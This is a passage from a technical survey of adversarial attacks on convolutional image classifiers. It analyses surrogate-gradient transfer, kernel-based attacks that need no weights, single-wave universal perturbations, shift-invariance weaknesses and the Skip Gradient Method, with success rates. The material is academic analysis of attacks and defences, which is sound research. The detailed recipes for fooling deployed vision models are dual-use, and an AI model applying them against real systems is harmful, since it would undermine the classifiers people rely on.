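- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own results. With adversarial training added, it kept 80% accuracy against their white-box attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another model. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the absence of all five signs doesn't prove a defence is sound, because some defences block gradients without showing any of the signs. Researchers had begun to treat that absence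 as proof.

Averaging is also limited because it removes random noise but not a constant error. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) makes this point and presents a defence that shifts the scores in a consistent direction. The defence targets attackers who only send queries. An attacker who had the weights and knew how the component computed the shift should be able to correct for it.

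### What a surrogate's gradient is worth

An attacker without the weights has to follow the gradient of a surrogate. How much this achieves can be worked out approximately, as Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, do. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss at the image $x$, and $\hat g$ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. For a small change $\delta$, the target's loss is roughly linear:

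$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot g.$$

If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change to $\varepsilon$, the attacker goes as far as possible in the surrogate's direction, so $\delta = \varepsilon\, \hat g / \|\hat g\|_2$. The gain in the target's loss is then

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\, \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon\, \|g\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker has $\hat g = g$ and a cosine of 1, and gains $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box gain that the surrogate delivers.

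Suppose the target's gradient has length 4 and the budget is 0.5. The white-box attacker raises the loss by 2. An attacker using a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the target's raises it by 0.4, a fifth as much, even though the two gradients are 78 degrees apart. A random direction in a space with 150,528 dimensions typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 0.003, with the target's gradient, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Two gradients that look almost perpendicular can therefore be much more similar than they would be by chance.

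The same arithmetic may explain why knowing the family helped untargeted attacks only a little and helped targeted ones, which have a harder goal, more. If a rise of 0.3 is enough to change the label in this example, an attack using the surrogate with a cosine of 0.2 already succeeds, and a better surrogate doesn't help. If the attacker needs a rise of 1.5, the surrogate must have a cosine of at least 0.75.

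When the budget limits the largest change to any pixel, the attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the surrogate's sign, and the gain becomes

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \sum_i g_i\, \text{sign}(\hat g_i), \qquad \text{against a white-box gain of } \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

Only the signs of the surrogate's gradient entries now matter, not their sizes. If $p$ is the share of correct signs, with each pixel weighted by $|g_i|$, an attack using the surrogate achieves a fraction $2p - 1$ of the white-box gain. When $p = 0.6$, this is a fifth, as in the earlier example with a linear score.

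These formulas hold only while the loss is close to linear. When the input changes more, the target's gradient changes direction. An iterated attack keeps recomputing its direction on the surrogate, whose loss may curve differently, so it can move toward a maximum of the surrogate's loss that the target's loss doesn't have.

### What Demontis and colleagues measured

Demontis and colleagues drew three quantities from this analysis. Alignment is the cosine between the two gradients. The size of the target's input gradient measures how steep its loss is, and so how much any attack can raise it. Variability measures how much the surrogate's loss at an attacked point changes when the attacker retrains the surrogate on a different sample of data. If the loss changes a lot, its peaks are probably specific to one training run and unlikely to appear in the target's loss.

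They tested these ideas on classifiers that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s. The models included linear classifiers, support vector machines (SVMs) and neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. They trained a weakly and a strongly regularised version of each. Regularisation is a penalty during training that keeps the learned function smooth. They trained the target and the surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images.

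Alignment predicted transfer well. Across the pairs of models, it had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of the error rate under the transferred attack to the error rate under the white-box attack, and 0.99 with the similarity of the two attacks' perturbations. On a second task, detecting malicious Android apps, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.91. A correlation of 0.69 accounts for a little under half of the variation, so transfer on that task depended largely on other factors.

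White-box attacks were more effective against steeper models. With a Euclidean budget of 1, the error rate under attack was 96% for a weakly regularised linear SVM and 19% for a strongly regularised one, which is less steep. Demontis and colleagues caution that such comparisons make sense only between models of the same type.

The most interesting results on the value of knowing the architecture are those for a single target. The table shows how well different surrogates worked against the weakly regularised neural network at the same budget. Without any attack, the network had an error rate of about 1%.

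| Surrogate | Cosine with the target's gradient | Errors caused |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 1 | 31% |
| Same architecture, other training images | 0.65 | 11% |
| Same architecture, strongly regularised | 0.68 | 13% |
| Linear SVM, strongly regularised | 0.67 | 13% |
| Linear SVM, weakly regularised | 0.28 | 3% |

As a surrogate, a smooth linear classifier did slightly better than a copy of the target's own architecture. Smoothness mattered much more than architecture. At a budget of 2, examples from the strongly regularised linear SVM caused an average error rate of 69% across all targets, compared with 22% for the weakly regularised one. An attacker can choose a smooth surrogate without knowing anything about the target.

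These results don't show that architecture is unimportant in general. Telling 8s from 9s is easy, with linear classifiers getting about 97% or 98% right, so very different models probably learn similar functions. The tests also included no convolutional networks. The results do show that alignment is the right thing to measure, and that sharing an architecture doesn't guarantee more of it.

### Why sharing an architecture might align gradients

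Any alignment between the gradients of two networks with the same architecture has to come from training, not from the architecture alone. Between untrained copies of a two-class network with independent random weights, the average cosine of the gradients is zero, because reversing the sign of every number in one copy's last layer gives an equally likely network whose gradient points exactly the opposite way.

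Training could align two networks in two ways. Networks trained on the same task may learn similar functions whatever their architecture, as Goodfellow and colleagues suggested. The architecture may also influence which features a network learns, since many sets of weights fit the training data and the architecture affects which of them training finds. Convolution, for instance, affects which spatial frequencies a network relies on. Knowing the architecture helps an attacker only because of this second effect.

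Awad and colleagues used integrated gradients to look for features that networks share. This method scores each pixel's importance by adding up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. The important pixels overlapped visibly for DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, one of the closely related pairs between which attacks transferred well. MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, was vulnerable to attacks made on EfficientNet, which Awad and colleagues attribute to components that MobileNetV3 borrows from EfficientNet's design. If they are right, shared components can help attacks transfer between two networks even when their names put them in different families. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from inspecting a few images and selecting pairs of networks between which attacks had already transferred well.

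### An attack from the architecture and the data

A more direct test would compute the target's gradient from the architecture and the training data, without any weights. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, do this for very wide networks. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly a training step on one image changes the network's output on another:

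$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x; w) \cdot \nabla_w f(x'; w),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights. In an ordinary network, the kernel changes as the weights change. As the layers become infinitely wide, and with suitable starting weights and a small learning rate, it stays constant throughout training and no longer depends on the random starting weights. Only the architecture determines it.

The trained network then has an explicit formula. If $X$ is the set of training images and $Y$ their labels, coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the average output after full training is

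$$f(x) = \Theta(x, X)\, \Theta(X, X)^{-1}\, Y.$$

In other words, the output is a weighted sum of the new image's similarities to all the training images, where the architecture defines what counts as similar. An attacker can differentiate the formula and take the step

$$x' = x - y\,\varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x f(x)\big)$$

without ever seeing the weights, and in principle before anyone has trained the network.

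Tsilivis and Kempe tested this on networks with one wide layer of trained units, whose non-linear function is ReLU (it passes positive numbers on and sets negative ones to zero), followed by a layer of fixed random signs. For this design, the kernel is

$$\Theta(x, x') = \left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\varphi}{2\pi}\right) x \cdot x',$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two images, treated as lists of numbers. For two images at an angle of 60 degrees, the factor in front is one third, while for an image compared with itself it is one half. A different non-linear function would give a different formula, and so a different attack.

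The networks had 1,000 or 10,000 units and were trained either to recognise the ten handwritten digits or to tell cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 photographs. Their gradients aligned very strongly with the kernel's throughout training. Adversarial examples computed from the kernel lowered accuracy about as much as white-box attacks did, and eventually to zero. Networks that started from different random weights also had nearly the same gradients. In this setting, knowing the architecture and the training data helps an attacker about as much as knowing the weights.

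Networks used in practice, however, are less wide and train with larger steps, so their kernels change substantially during training and the formula no longer describes them. Tsilivis and Kempe say that the attack needs thorough study on other architectures and datasets. The attacker also needs the training data, which is often harder to obtain than the architecture.

The experiment also does not show what happens when the attacker uses the kernel of the wrong architecture. Tsilivis and Kempe split the kernel's prediction into separate features and found that the leading ones looked much the same across seven architectures, some fully connected and some convolutional. That similarity would help attacks transfer between architectures and make knowing the right one less valuable. But the leading features are mostly robust, meaning that small perturbations do not easily disturb them. The fragile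 features, which look like noise to a person, tend to come later, and they may differ between architectures even when the leading ones are similar. Tsilivis and Kempe also note that the kernel of a deeper fully connected network is a fairly simple function of the kernel of a shallower one. This may help explain why attacks transfer between networks that differ mainly in depth, as members of one family often do.

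### Reading the design off the perturbation

If a network's architecture shapes its gradient, the perturbations that attackers compute from that gradient should carry traces of the architecture. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for these traces in convolutional networks in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* They trained 135 networks, one for each combination of five architectures (three ResNets and two VGGs), three filter sizes, three activation functions (the non-linear functions after each layer) and three levels of sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). They then attacked each network and trained a small classifier to recover these properties from the perturbations alone.

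When all the networks were nine-layer ResNets, the classifier had to identify the filter size, activation function and sparsity. It was right 95% of the time for projected gradient descent and 97% for the fast gradient sign method, compared with 33% for guessing. It was right only 44% of the time for Square, a random-search attack that uses no gradients, as one would expect if the gradient carries the information. When the classifier also had to identify the architecture, it chose the right one of the five for 96% of the perturbations from projected gradient descent.

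These figures probably overstate how much the design alone reveals. The test images were new, but the perturbations came from the same networks used to train the classifier, so it could have learned to recognise those individual networks, weights included, instead of properties shared by all networks of one design. Its accuracy fell sharply on perturbations from an architecture absent from its training data, so a given activation function does not affect perturbations in the same way in every network. Separating the two explanations would require training several networks of each design and testing the classifier on networks left out of its training data.

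The transfer results are more relevant to an attacker choosing a surrogate. Yao and colleagues made adversarial examples on one version of the nine-layer ResNet and tested them on versions that differed in one or more properties. Each target classified 90% to 92% of unaltered images correctly.

| What differs between surrogate and target | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same network) | 0% |
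| Sparsity | 10.9% |
| Filter size | 31.2% |
| Activation function | 50.1% |
| Filter size and activation function | 63.3% |
| All three | 66.3% |

The first row is a white-box attack, so the difference between its 0% and any other row reflects a change of both design and weights. Comparing the other rows with each other is more informative, because the surrogate's weights differ from the target's in all of them. A surrogate with the wrong activation function left the target 50% accurate, while one with the wrong sparsity left it only 11% accurate. There is reason to expect this, because under the backward rule the derivative of the activation function enters the gradient at every layer. Yao and colleagues also found that the perturbations that transferred most easily between two networks were the hardest to trace to the right one. This would be expected if transfer and tracing both depend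 on how similar the networks' gradients are.

Part of the contrast may have other causes. Yao and colleagues made networks sparse by removing the smallest weights, and if they started from the same trained network each time, the versions would still share many of the remaining weights. Some activation functions may also make a target harder to attack from any surrogate. Examples made on ReLU networks, for instance, transferred poorly to networks with the smoother functions tanh and ELU. If so, matching the target's activation function would appear to help more than it does. Even so, the differences are large for networks with the same number of layers trained on the same images, which suggests that an attacker who knows only the family may be missing important details.

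## What weaknesses come from convolution itself?

An attacker who knows only that an image classifier is convolutional still knows that its convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position. These filters can strengthen, weaken or shift a wave pattern, such as evenly spaced stripes, but cannot turn it into a different pattern. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, exploited this property with a very simple attack that added the same faint wave pattern to every image. Under this attack, four ImageNet classifiers changed between 35% and 50% of their predictions.

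### Why waves pass through a convolution

Take a row of $n$ pixel values, numbered from 0 to $n-1$, and a filter with weights $k_p$. The layer computes

$$y_j = \sum_p k_p\, x_{j+p}.$$

Near the end of the row, the filter needs values that do not exist. Wrap-around padding takes them from the other end, as if the row were a ring. Now let the input be a wave that completes $u$ cycles around the ring. It is easiest to write with complex numbers, as $x_j = \omega^{uj}$ with $\omega = e^{2\pi\sqrt{-1}/n}$. Then

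$$y_j = \sum_p k_p\, \omega^{u(j+p)} = \Big(\sum_p k_p\, \omega^{up}\Big)\,\omega^{uj} = \hat k(u)\, x_j.$$

The sum in brackets does not depend on the position $j$, so the output is the input wave times a single number, $\hat k(u)$. Any row of $n$ values is a sum of $n$ such waves, which together form the Fourier basis. In that basis the layer's matrix is diagonal, so each wave has its own multiplier and no wave affects another. The waves are also perpendicular, so no input can grow by a larger factor than the wave with the largest multiplier.

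A filter that subtracts each value's left neighbour, $y_j = x_j - x_{j-1}$, has the multiplier $1-\omega^{-u}$, whose size is $2\sin(\pi u/n)$. On a row of four values, it turns the fastest wave, $(1,-1,1,-1)$, into $(2,-2,2,-2)$, and the constant row, $(1,1,1,1)$, into zeros. A filter that adds the left neighbour does the reverse, doubling the constant row and erasing the fastest wave. Both filters have the same waves, and the weights determine only which wave grows most. *LOTOS* (2024) uses in a proof the fact that any two wrap-around convolutions with one input and one output channel have the same singular vectors (the perpendicular directions that a matrix stretches or shrinks), only in a different order. So an attacker who doesn't know the weights still knows which directions to consider.

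Images have two dimensions, so their waves have one frequency across and another down. Colour images also have three channels, and later layers often have hundreds. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) worked out this general case in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*. A convolutional layer still never mixes different frequencies, but at each frequency it mixes the channels with a small matrix. Each entry of the matrix is the Fourier transform, at that frequency, of the filter that links one input channel to one output channel.

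Tsuzuku and Sato extended the result to several linear layers in a row. The layers' matrices multiply at each frequency, so the input direction that the whole stack amplifies most is a single wave, with a particular strength in each colour channel. The result still holds with skip connections, which only add the identity matrix at each frequency, and with batch normalisation, which only rescales channels once training is over. If a layer moves its filter $s$ pixels at a time instead of one, the most amplified direction becomes a combination of up to $s^2$ waves, because skipping pixels can make different waves identical. For example, taking every second value of $(1,-1,1,-1)$ gives $(1,1)$, the same as for a constant row.

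All this assumes wrap-around padding and linear layers, and most real networks have neither. They usually pad with zeros, so the left-neighbour filter turns $(1,1,1,1)$ into $(1,0,0,0)$ instead of erasing it. Sedghi and colleagues treat wrap-around as an approximation, which should be good for a 3-by-3 filter on a 224-by-224 image, where fewer than 2% of positions touch the edge. On a 7-by-7 grid deep inside a network, about half of them do. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) corrects the multipliers for layers that do not wrap around, and Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, relate the largest amplification under wrap-around padding to the largest under zero padding.

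The non-linear functions between layers are a bigger problem. ReLU turns $(1,-1,1,-1)$ into $(1,0,1,0)$, which is a mixture of the constant and the fastest wave. So in a real network, an attacker can use the theory only to choose which patterns to try, and has to test whether they work.

### One wave for every image

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a model on many inputs. Attackers usually compute one by optimising all the pixel values over a large set of images. Tsuzuku and Sato instead chose only the two frequencies of a wave, added the wave to all three colour channels, and clipped pixel values to the valid range. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet predictions that changed when each pixel could change by at most 10/255. GoogLeNet is another deep convolutional network of the period.

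| Network | Random noise | Single wave | Optimised universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2 | 34.6 | 45.5 |
| ResNet | 8.5 | 38.7 | 49.7 |
| VGG | 11.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 |
| DenseNet | 9.5 | 36.8 | 56.0 |

The same wave was used against all four networks. With twice the budget, it changed 62% to 76% of predictions. These figures count every changed prediction, including any changes from one wrong label to another.

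Tsuzuku and Sato could not tell from the architecture which wave to use, so they tried the possible frequencies on batches of images, averaged the results over these same four networks, and kept the frequency that worked best. That wave might have worked less well on a fifth network, so the results do not show what an attacker could achieve without any testing.

Knowing that the target is convolutional greatly reduces the testing an attacker has to do. The attacker would have to choose 150,528 values for an ordinary universal perturbation of a 224-by-224 colour image, but only two for the wave. Small filters reduce the testing further. The multiplier of a filter three pixels wide is a sum of only three terms, so it changes slowly with frequency, and the attacker can test widely spaced frequencies and then search around the best one. The attacker needs to see only the target's output labels.

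On CIFAR-10, single waves changed 51% to 82% of the predictions of four convolutional networks, while random noise changed 5% to 8%. Two comparisons support the idea that this weakness comes from convolution. Changing a single pixel by as much as possible altered almost no predictions, so not every simple set of directions fools a network. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units had no comparably sensitive frequencies on most datasets.

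But convolution does not guarantee the weakness. On handwritten digits, three of the four convolutional networks changed fewer than 1% of their predictions, even with a budget of 30/255. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports a similar test with single waves on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An ordinary ResNet made many errors at high frequencies, but BiT, a larger ResNet pretrained on many more images, withstood most of the waves, as did a vision transformer. Both ResNets are convolutional, so the difference between them must come from their size, their training or other design details.

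### Why small shared filters may favour high frequencies

The Fourier derivation treats all frequencies alike, but Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that training pushes networks with small convolutional filters towards high frequencies, which carry fine detail.

They start from earlier theory about linear networks. However many layers such a network has, it reduces to a single list of weights $\beta$, one per input value. In a fully connected network, training tends towards the list with the smallest Euclidean length among those that fit the data. If the network instead has $L$ layers and uses filters as wide as the image, training tends to minimise

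$$\Big(\sum_u |\hat\beta(u)|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2},$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the Fourier transform of $\beta$. With $L=2$ this is the sum of the strengths of all the waves in $\beta$. One wave of strength 1 has a sum of 1, while four waves of strength 0.5 have the same Euclidean length but a sum of 2. Training therefore favours solutions that use few frequencies.

This does not explain why those frequencies should be high, and real filters are usually much smaller than the image. Ortega Caro and colleagues address this with the uncertainty principle, the mathematical fact that a pattern cannot be narrow both in space and in frequency. A filter with one non-zero weight responds equally to every frequency, while a filter that responds to only one frequency has to be a wave as wide as the image. A small filter therefore cannot respond only to low frequencies.

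The principle sets a minimum for a small filter's high-frequency response, but it does not make the filter prefer high frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues' proof of their theorem for several layers also relies on a false claim, that a stack's share of low-frequency energy is at most the product of its layers' shares. A smoothing filter with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, applied to a row of four values, has two thirds of its energy in the constant pattern. If the claim were true, two such filters in sequence would have at most 44% of their energy there, but they have 89%. Stacking small filters can make a network favour low frequencies more, so the evidence for a high-frequency bias has to come from experiments.

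In the most informative experiment, Ortega Caro and colleagues added a faint signal to every training and test image in CIFAR-10. The signal was a random pattern, different for each of the ten classes and restricted to a band of low, middle or high frequencies. A network that picks up the signal can label almost every image correctly. The networks were linear and reached only about 40% to 43% accuracy without the signal. The table gives the test accuracy of the networks with three hidden layers.

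| Network | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, shared across positions | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small filters, separate weights at each position | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Image-wide filters, shared across positions | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

The second row is a control called a locally connected network, in which each unit still sees only a small patch but no two positions share weights. It used the middle and high signals far less than the convolutional network did, so small filters alone do not produce the effect. The third row shows that sharing weights isn't enough either. A fully connected linear network can represent any function that the convolutional one can, so its failure comes from the solution that training found.

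Signal strength differed between bands, so results are comparable only within a column. Depth also mattered, as the network with small shared filters reached only 53.6% on the high-frequency signal when it had one hidden layer instead of three.

Adversarial perturbations followed a similar pattern. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, compared networks on five datasets. Perturbations for networks with small shared filters generally had more high-frequency energy than those for locally connected networks or networks with image-wide filters. The exceptions were handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, probably because these images contain little useful fine detail, so learning high frequencies doesn't help.

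Vision transformers use almost no convolution, and they largely lack the bias toward high-frequency perturbations. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10 and compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they had stopped at a similar accuracy of about 80%. The transformers' perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies. A transformer's first layer is still a kind of convolution, because it applies the same weights to every patch of the image. When the researchers gave each patch its own weights, the energy shifted further toward low frequencies.

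Removing convolution changed which perturbations worked, but it did not make the transformers safe. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 1,000 steps, projected gradient descent succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every transformer, with or without the shared first layer, and on 100% for ResNet-18.

### High, middle or low?

Tsuzuku and Sato found that their ImageNet networks were most sensitive to low- and middle-frequency waves and fairly robust to high-frequency ones. Universal perturbations that other researchers had optimised for ImageNet networks also appeared to exploit this lower range. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) describes the wider literature as contradictory, with some studies tracing the weakness of networks to high frequencies and others reporting successful low-frequency attacks.

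Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-18 networks trained on different image datasets. The attack's gradients were strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but at low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and a smaller version of it. Other architectures behaved similarly. When the researchers trained networks on images with a random 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies removed, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet, so the networks evidently needed different frequencies for the two tasks.

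Architecture affects the frequencies of adversarial examples even when the dataset stays the same, so Maiya and colleagues go too far in concluding that these frequencies depend only on the dataset. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, made adversarial images, blurred them to remove all but the lowest frequencies, and then restored the higher ones step by step. On CIFAR-10, heavily blurred adversarial images were no harder for convolutional networks than equally blurred ordinary ones. As detail returned, accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Vision transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on adversarial images than on ordinary ones at low frequencies, and their accuracy also ended at zero. The middle and high frequencies therefore lowered accuracy most for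 convolutional networks, and the low and middle ones did so for transformers.

The findings are compatible if the dataset determines which frequencies are useful and the architecture shifts a network's preference among them. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise attributes the frequencies of perturbations to both the dataset and the model's bias. Ortega Caro and colleagues claim only that convolution shifts perturbations towards higher frequencies than other designs would on the same data. This is consistent with low and middle frequencies being the most damaging on ImageNet. They found higher-frequency perturbations for convolutional ImageNet networks than for transformers, with hybrids in between, but these were ready-made models that may also have differed in their training.

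An attacker who knows that the target is convolutional thus has good reason to try waves, but needs to know something about the training images to choose which frequencies to try first. High frequencies are a reasonable first guess for a classifier of small pictures like those in CIFAR-10, and low to middle frequencies are better for one trained on ImageNet.

The same bias can distort comparisons of robustness between architectures. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) points out that popular attacks inject high-frequency noise, which may put convolutional networks at a disadvantage compared with transformers. A convolutional network that does worse under such an attack is not necessarily weaker against other kinds of perturbation.

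### When shifting the image must not change the label

Sharing a filter across positions also means that when an object moves to the right, the layer's outputs move right with it. Many networks then average each channel over all positions, which discards the location. With wrap-around padding and filters that move one pixel at a time, such a network is shift-invariant, meaning it gives an image and every shifted copy the same label. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows that this useful property can bring images closer to the decision boundary, the border between regions the classifier labels differently.

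The argument is simplest for a linear score $w \cdot x$ on an image with $d$ pixels. Let $x^s$ be the image shifted by $s$ positions. Over all $d$ shifts, every weight meets every pixel value exactly once, so the average score is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{s} w \cdot x^s = \frac{1}{d}\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big).$$

If a linear classifier puts every shifted copy of an image on the same side of its boundary, the average of those copies must lie on that side too. That average depends only on the image's total brightness. A shift-invariant linear classifier can therefore separate two classes only if one is brighter overall than the other.

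Suppose one class consists of a single white dot (pixel value 1) on a grey background (0), and the other of a single black dot (−1) on the same background. The two images are a distance of 2 apart, so a linear classifier that need not be shift-invariant can place its boundary at a distance of 1 from each. A shift-invariant linear classifier has to place the boundary where the total brightness is zero. The white-dot image has a total brightness of 1, so in a 28-by-28 image the attacker can reach the boundary by darkening each of the 784 pixels by 1/784. This change has a Euclidean length of only 1/28, or about 0.036, and a person would still see a white dot. For an image with $d$ pixels the distance to the boundary is $1/\sqrt d$, so larger images are more vulnerable.

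Singla and colleagues prove that infinitely wide, two-layer convolutional networks that average over positions learn this same boundary. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, which Tsilivis and Kempe used to compute attacks without weights. Ordinary trained networks also came close to the predicted $1/\sqrt d$. The weak direction here is a uniform change in brightness, which is the lowest frequency, so this effect differs from the bias towards fine detail.

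For real classification tasks, which rarely depend on brightness alone, the evidence comes from experiments. Singla and colleagues trained networks with one layer of 28-by-28 filters on handwritten digits and varied only the amount of wrap-around padding. Without padding, each filter fits in one position and the network is fully connected, while with 28 pixels of padding the filters slide over the whole image. Going from no padding to 28 pixels raised the share of images that kept their predicted label after a random shift from 18% to 98%. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to projected gradient descent.

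Among the ready-made convolutional ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet was the least shift-invariant and the most robust. Two vision transformers were also less shift-invariant and more robust than two ResNets. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the networks differ in many other ways and, as noted above, the choice of attack may favour transformers.

Shift invariance can also help the defender. Singla and colleagues built two artificial datasets and measured the average distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find. When each class consisted of 50 random patterns, the distance was 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a shift-invariant one. When the classes consisted of waves of different frequencies, the distances were 0.129 and 0.272 respectively. Shifting a random pattern produces many new patterns that the network must also classify, which leaves less room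 between the classes. Shifting a wave only produces a mixture of the sine and cosine waves that the class already contains. An attacker therefore needs to know something about the data to tell whether shift invariance makes a network more fragile.

### Convolutional networks with random weights

Everything so far concerns either trained networks or simplified models of them. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proves that adversarial examples exist even for networks whose weights are random. The input has $n$ positions with $d$ channels each, and the sign of the output gives the label. In the more general of two theorems, only the first layer has to be convolutional. The non-linear functions must be odd, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, and $d$ must be even. For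 any fixed input $x_0$ and any $\tau > 0$, the probability is at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$ that either the output is exactly zero or some input $x$ with a different sign satisfies

$$\|x - x_0\| \le \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{d-2}}\, \|x_0\|_{\text{sp}}.$$

Here $\|x_0\|_{\text{sp}}$ is the largest factor by which the input, written as a matrix with $d$ rows and $n$ columns, stretches a vector. It is at most the input's ordinary length $\|x_0\|$ and at least $\|x_0\|/\sqrt{\min(d,n)}$.

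The proof relies on the fact that random filters of the usual kind are equally likely to point in any direction. Applying the same rotation to the list of $d$ channel values at every position therefore doesn't change the distribution of a random network's outputs, so we can treat the network as fixed and the input as randomly rotated. Because the functions are odd, positive and negative outputs are equally common among the rotated inputs. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to any set that contains half of all rotations. A typical input is therefore close to both inputs with positive outputs and inputs with negative outputs. A second theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth with enough channels.

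The strength of the guarantee depends on the number of channels. With 1,026 channels, the theorem guarantees with 90% probability that there is a sign change within 31% of the input's length, whatever the input. If there are also at least 1,026 positions and the input is random, the figure falls to about 1%. Real images probably fall somewhere in between, because their neighbouring positions resemble each other. The theorem guarantees nothing for an ordinary colour image, because it doesn't apply to an odd number of channels. Even without that restriction, the formula would give a bound at least 2.7 times the image's length.

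These theorems show that adversarial examples can arise without training, but not that convolution in particular causes them, since earlier work proved similar results for random fully connected networks. They also give an attacker no practical help. Daniely's proof does not provide a way to find the perturbation. Some of the earlier proofs showed that a single gradient step is enough, but computing that step requires the weights.

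## How are attacks fitted to the parts of a convolutional network?

An attacker who holds a surrogate knows all its parts and can fit the attack to them. Most such attacks need no information about the target. They change how the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient, or which of the surrogate's values the attacker tries to disturb, so that the perturbation depends less on that particular network. Visible patches are the main exception, because they exploit a weakness in the target's design.

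### Skip connections

Write each block of a ResNet as $z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$, where the branch $f_{i+1}$ contains the convolutions. A small change in $z_i$ reaches the next block both directly and through the branch, so the rate of change is $1 + f'_{i+1}$. For three blocks, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_3}\,(1+f_3')(1+f_2')(1+f_1').$$

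In a real network each $f'$ is a Jacobian and the 1 stands for the identity matrix. Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one for each route through the blocks:

$$1 + (f_1'+f_2'+f_3') + (f_2'f_1'+f_3'f_1'+f_3'f_2') + f_3'f_2'f_1'.$$

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced the Skip Gradient Method in *Skip Connections Matter*. On the backward pass, it multiplies every branch term by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so each bracket becomes $1+\gamma f'$. The forward pass stays the same. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a route through one branch keeps half its weight, a route through two keeps a quarter, and the route through all three keeps an eighth.

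If every $f'$ were 1, the exact product would be $2^3 = 8$, and the direct route would supply an eighth of it. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the product is $1.5^3 = 3.375$, and the direct route supplies 30%. The smaller total doesn't affect an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, but changing the balance between the routes can reverse that sign. If the $f'$ values are 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, the exact product is −1.125 and the adjusted one is about 0.39, so the attacker would move that input in the opposite direction.

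The attacker deliberately departs from the surrogate's true gradient. Wu and colleagues got the idea from a test in which they attacked ResNet-18 and tried the resulting images on VGG-19. The success rate was 52.5% with the ordinary gradient and 62.1% when the gradient bypassed the last two branches.

They then ran a ten-step projected gradient descent attack on several surrogates, with a budget of 16/255, and tested the resulting images on Inception-v3. The table shows the percentage of 5,000 images on which the untargeted attack succeeded.

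| Surrogate | Ordinary gradient | Branches shrunk, $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4 | 43.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8 | 36.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6 | 44.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7 | 57.4 |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0 | 65.5 |

Inception-v3 has no skip connections, so the method exploits the surrogate's design, not the target's. The best value of $\gamma$ also depended mainly on the surrogate, so an attacker can tune it on any second model without using the target. It was about 0.5 for DenseNets and 0.2 for ResNets, and using 0.2 raised the rate for ResNet-152 further, to 57.2%. The change barely reduced the attack's success on the surrogates themselves, which stayed above 99%.

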